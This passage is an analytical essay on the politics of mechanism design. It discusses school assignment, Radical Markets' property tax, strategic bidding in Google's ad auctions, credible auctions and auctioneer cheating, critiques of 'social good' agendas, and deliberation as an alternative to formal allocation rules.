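| | Risk of losing home without help | Risk with help |
|---|---|---|
| Household P | 90% | 80% |
| Household Q | 40% | 10% |

If the city wants as few families as possible to lose their homes, it should help Q, because that would reduce the expected number from 1.3 to 1.0, while helping P would reduce it only to 1.2. But if the city wants to reduce the risk for whoever is worst off, it should help P. Abebe and colleagues cite research showing that these two objectives can rank households in exactly opposite orders. A council that promises to "prevent homelessness" hasn't chosen between these objectives, and a caseworker might make the choice without noticing.

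Some American courts, for example, use statistical tools to estimate the risk of releasing a person before trial. The legally relevant risks are flight and violence, but many tools instead predict whether the person will miss a court date, which people often do because they have no transport or got the time wrong. Critics could identify this mismatch because the tools' makers had to specify what to predict. More than a hundred civil rights organisations have opposed the tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them.

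Boston's experience supports both sides. When economists asked whether pupils should be able to trade priorities, they prompted a public discussion of what sibling priority was for. But the order in which the computer filled seats kept the city's compromise on walk zones from working for more than a decade, even though the economists had disclosed that order in a footnote. In the first case, someone had explained the choice to officials in plain words, which publishing a formula doesn't do by itself.

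Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that formal choices are often neither open nor inclusive. Designers tend to use the data they already have, and some values are hard to quantify. People who care most about those values may think the decision that matters is whether to use a computer at all.

### Have stakeholders stopped objecting?

Political argument continued in cities that adopted mechanism design for school assignment. Amsterdam's parents went to court over a ban on swapping places, San Francisco voted to replace its system, and thousands of people took part in Boston's 2012 debate about school zones. Hitzig claims only that mechanism design "may obstruct" criticism, and these cases suggest a limited version of that claim. People protest about results they can see, such as two children who each want the other's place, but they rarely protest about something like Boston's processing order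 because they don't know it exists.

Institutions can also respond to an objection by improving the system when the objector wanted something else. Abebe and colleagues recall the sociologist Kevin Haggerty's warning that opponents of surveillance cameras, by arguing that the cameras didn't work, encouraged the authorities to get better ones. A parent who complains about a school lottery because she wants another good school may likewise get a better lottery instead.

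But allocation systems sometimes draw attention to the shortage itself. Critics condemned a Los Angeles system that ranked homeless people for scarce housing because it treated a basic need as something to ration. The system helped the city produce a report on homelessness in January 2016, and funding for low-income housing then increased. The system evidently did not prevent this increase, though this doesn't prove that it caused it.

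### Redesigning a whole society

Boston's economists changed one procedure, whereas Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's 2018 book *Radical Markets* proposed using mechanism design to reorganise property and voting. Under their property tax, each owner declares a price, pays tax on it every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At a tax rate of 5%, an owner who declares a price of $300,000 for her home pays $15,000 a year. Declaring $400,000 would make a forced sale less likely but raise her tax to $20,000. The rule discourages owners from exaggerating or understating what their property is worth to them.

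But the rule also settles a political question by taking away the right to refuse to sell your home. Owners can report only a price, and a rich owner can more easily afford a high one. *The Technological Politics of Mechanism Design*, a 2019 essay by Hitzig, Lily Hu and Salomé Viljoen, responds to the book and extends the debate about the method's politics from a single policy to a programme for society.

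Weyl (2019), in *RadicalxChange academic agenda*, called the critics' essay an important contribution, and he shares some of their unease about experts. Economists usually influence policy by giving officials technical advice that the public can't follow, which Alvin Roth has called "whispering in the ear of princes". Weyl wants them to argue in public instead, and he founded a movement, RadicalxChange, to encourage this. He also acknowledges that the book left some questions open, including how to divide the revenue from the property tax. He calls its formula "completely arbitrary". How to share the proceeds of a society's property is a question of justice, and the mechanism doesn't answer it.

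Other economists object to the proposals on practical grounds. Levine (2020), in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*, argues that most of the book applies mechanisms designed for narrow purposes to problems they don't suit. Better-designed mechanisms might meet Levine's objection, but they would not satisfy a critic who thinks that people should be able to keep their homes. Weyl has since accepted that the ideas have many weaknesses. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, he still supports experiments with them and writes that he knows of no large-scale harm from the experiments so far.

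### When the designer profits from what people reveal

School districts and food charities at least aim to serve the people who use their mechanisms, but a company may design a mechanism to make money from its participants. Garg says many researchers in his field believe that people have complex preferences and information that the government lacks, and that a well-designed mechanism can uncover them. In *Design choices* (2021), the critics Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan ask what happens when the organisation that uncovers this information can use it against the people who supplied it.

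Their main example is online advertising. When someone searches Google, advertisers compete for the positions around the results. Google has used an auction in which each advertiser pays, per click, roughly the next-highest bid. This is simpler than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges each participant for the loss she causes the others, but an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding something other than what a click is worth to her.

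Suppose the top position gets 10 clicks and the second gets 9. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $6 and $2, and the last two bid honestly. The first advertiser's profit depends on her bid and on the rule:

| Her bid | Position | Profit under Google's rule | Profit under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (honest) | Top | 10 × (10 − 6) = $40 | 100 − 24 = $76 |
| $5 | Second | 9 × (10 − 2) = $72 | 90 − 18 = $72 |

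Under Google's rule, she earns more by understating her value. The example leaves out that the real auction also adjusts bids for the quality of each ad. A simple rule isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since the food-bank directors also chose a payment rule for its clarity even though it rewards guesswork. But Google can't defend its rule by saying that it encourages honest bids, as the other rule would have.

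A second problem arises even when the rule is strategy-proof. Say an advertiser who values an ad at $10 enters a second-price auction every day, and her closest rival bids $4. She bids $10, pays $4 and gains $6. If the company running the auction learns from her bids, it can set a minimum price of $9 for the next day, so that she pays $9 and gains only $1. Bidding her true value was her best strategy within each auction, but it cost her $5 a day afterwards. Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers in most of Google's search auctions pay the minimum price, which suggests that the company had learnt to set it between the two highest bids. They add that platforms sometimes accept lower revenue for a time to get better data about participants.

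Google also had an advantage in the market for ads on other companies' websites. It ran the leading exchange, provided tools to buyers and sellers, and sometimes placed its own bids. Viljoen and colleagues wrote in 2021, so their account doesn't cover later changes.

The argument is more troubling when it concerns people who drive or deliver for a living than when it concerns advertisers, which are businesses, many of them able to look after themselves. Companies such as Uber classify drivers as independent contractors, which saves the cost of employee benefits. Because contractors can choose when and where to work, the company can't simply send them to places with too few cars. Instead it changes prices and decides what the app shows. According to research that Viljoen and colleagues cite, higher "surge" fares may reflect a prediction rather than a measured rise in demand, and are meant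 to keep passengers' waits short. A driver who has paid for the petrol to cross the city for a surge fare might find that thirty others have done the same and the fare is back to normal, while passengers still benefit from the shorter waits.

Each driver chooses freely in the sense the theory requires, because she can ignore the offer or log off. But the company writes the options, sees everyone's responses and can test new prices continually. Facebook has taken a similar approach to advertising, trying things because they are easy to try and some of them work. One of its researchers said, "We don't always have good theoretical bases for the things that we try."

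Viljoen and colleagues consider whether companies misused a theory that was meant to serve the public, or whether the theory always lent itself to such use. They favour the second explanation, citing the US government's 1994 auction of radio frequencies, when telecommunications companies lobbied for designs that would benefit them. They also describe an experimental branch of the field that focuses less on people's reasoning than on finding rules that produce the desired behaviour.

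Like a platform, Feeding America collects bids and adjusts the supply of its currency in response to the market. But it returns the currency to the food banks every night, and they voted to adopt the rules. Both organisations can use the same auction theory, so the harm that Viljoen and colleagues describe seems to depend more on who owns the mechanism and what participants can do about its rules than on the mathematics. Auction theory can also help critics show exactly how an advertiser loses by being honest.

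### Could the organiser cheat without anyone noticing?

Most of the theory assumes that the designer follows her own rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) drops this assumption. Suppose you bid $100 in a sealed second-price auction, and the next-highest bid is $70. You should pay $70, but the auctioneer charges you $99. You can't object, because for all you know, someone bid $99. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

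In their model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. She can cheat safely if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules, given some set of bids by the others. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by cheating safely. Akbarpour and Li studied auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, assuming that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent and follow the same pattern. They proved that such an auction can have at most two of three desirable properties:

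| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing other bids. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that someone is still bidding after your last rival has left at $70. But she doesn't know that you would pay $100. For all she knows, you might leave at $85, and she would lose the sale. If she has chosen a good minimum price at the start, this risk outweighs the expected gain.

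The auctioneer in a sealed second-price auction can cheat safely because bidders have told her the most they would pay. In theory, a designer loses nothing by asking people to report their types directly, but Akbarpour and Li show that this holds only if people can trust the organiser. The same reasoning applies to the advertiser whose honest bids raised her future prices. In an ascending auction, the company would have learnt only that she was willing to pay more than $4.

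Later research has found more ways to cheat and new protections. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, prove that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction stops being credible if only the seller knows what the object costs her. Bidders can't tell what minimum price she should have set, so she can adjust it after seeing some of the bids. An ascending auction can still be credible in this case. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an auction that achieves all three properties by having participants communicate over a public channel, if bidders' values follow certain patterns.

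*Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) extends the idea beyond auctions to a simple decision about a public good. A housing office could likewise cheat Ana, one of the three tenants in the earlier example, by giving flat X to an official's nephew and telling her that someone else had drawn a better number. She could detect this if the tenants drew their numbers and chose their flats in the same room. If there were thousands of applicants, the office could instead publish each applicant's lottery number, list and result under a code, although applicants would lose some privacy.

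Credibility gives stakeholders reason to believe that an organiser will follow the announced rule, but no influence over what the rule is. A platform that openly raised its minimum prices in line with advertisers' past bids could still run a credible auction each day. Boston's computer also followed its designers' instructions when it filled the walk-zone seats first.

### The politics of "social good"

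Criticism of companies and their auctions doesn't automatically apply to researchers who want to help disadvantaged people. In the short paper *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, Reiber (2026) looks for political ideology in Mechanism Design for Social Good, the research agenda that Abebe and Goldner set out in 2018. Reiber asks which values a project promotes, which constraints it accepts as real, and what action it proposes.

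Reiber finds that the agenda's values are access, opportunity and efficiency. Its constraints are that people pursue their own interests and that housing and jobs are distributed through markets. The agenda discusses trade and disease in developing countries without mentioning colonialism, and it covers ways to allocate housing but not whether housing should be a market good. It nearly always proposes a new technology, such as a trading service for farmers or a better waiting list. Reiber concludes that the agenda presents progress as coming from technology instead of "structural transformation or collective action".

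This fairly describes most of the examples, but it leaves out Abebe and Goldner's own doubts about tools for allocating housing. Abebe later co-wrote *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, which discusses how technical research can support deeper reform. Reiber analyses only what the agenda proposes, so the paper can't show whether the projects made structural change less likely.

Reiber takes mechanism design's concern with incentives to mean that people act out of competition and not cooperation, but a designer can guard against lying without believing that everyone lies. For example, deferred acceptance protects honest families from strategic ones, whether there are many strategic families or only a few.

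Still, rules designed for selfish people may change how people behave. Li gives an example from Stanford's economics department, where graduate students choose offices in turn. An auction would show who most wanted each office, but it could weaken the students' feeling that they share the building as equals. If a mechanism can damage cooperation in this way, a community has reason to discuss whether it wants one before anyone designs it.

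### Talking first, or talking instead

People who deliberate exchange reasons before they decide, and they may change their minds or suggest options that no rule for combining numbers could produce. In the nursery example, five residents proposed weights for distance of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, and the median rule produced 30. In a meeting, the resident who answered 100 might explain that no bus runs before eight in her area. The others might then raise their numbers, or someone might suggest an earlier bus, which would solve her problem without changing the formula.

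Discussion can also make later voting work better. Under the median rule, a parent may gain by lying if she thinks distance should count for everything or nothing, but she might drop that view after hearing how a compromise would work. Or the group might realise that it is arguing about two questions and vote on them separately.

Deliberation is a practical replacement for a mechanism when few people are involved and the decision matters a lot to each. Three tenants could easily meet to divide three flats. But if 10,000 families each spoke for three minutes about school places, the meeting would last 500 hours. A city could invite a small group instead, but it would have to choose the members, and the other families would have no direct say.

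Meetings also favour confident speakers who have time to attend. People can misrepresent their interests in a discussion just as they can on a form, and there is no theorem guaranteeing that honest speakers won't be disadvantaged. If the group can't agree, it has to vote, which brings back all the problems of combining preferences. People can also deliberate at length from a mistaken belief, as Boston's residents did about the walk-zone priority until the economists used simulations to show them the real choice.

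The time people spend deliberating is easier to justify when they are designing a rule that will decide many cases. Suppose 15 people each spend 100 hours designing a market for donated food that then allocates 50,000 loads. Their discussion takes less than two minutes of one person's time per load. If the same 15 people instead met for ten minutes about every load, each load would take two and a half hours of their combined time, and milk would spoil before they could allocate it. In Robertson and colleagues' proposal for schools, deliberation about collective goals similarly comes before families rank schools.

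This division leaves people who didn't take part in the discussion dependent on those who did. The food banks outside Feeding America's redesign group could at least vote on the group's proposal. Boston's parents could speak at a hearing, but only the School Committee could vote. The division also requires some way to reopen the discussion when circumstances change or the rule doesn't work as intended.
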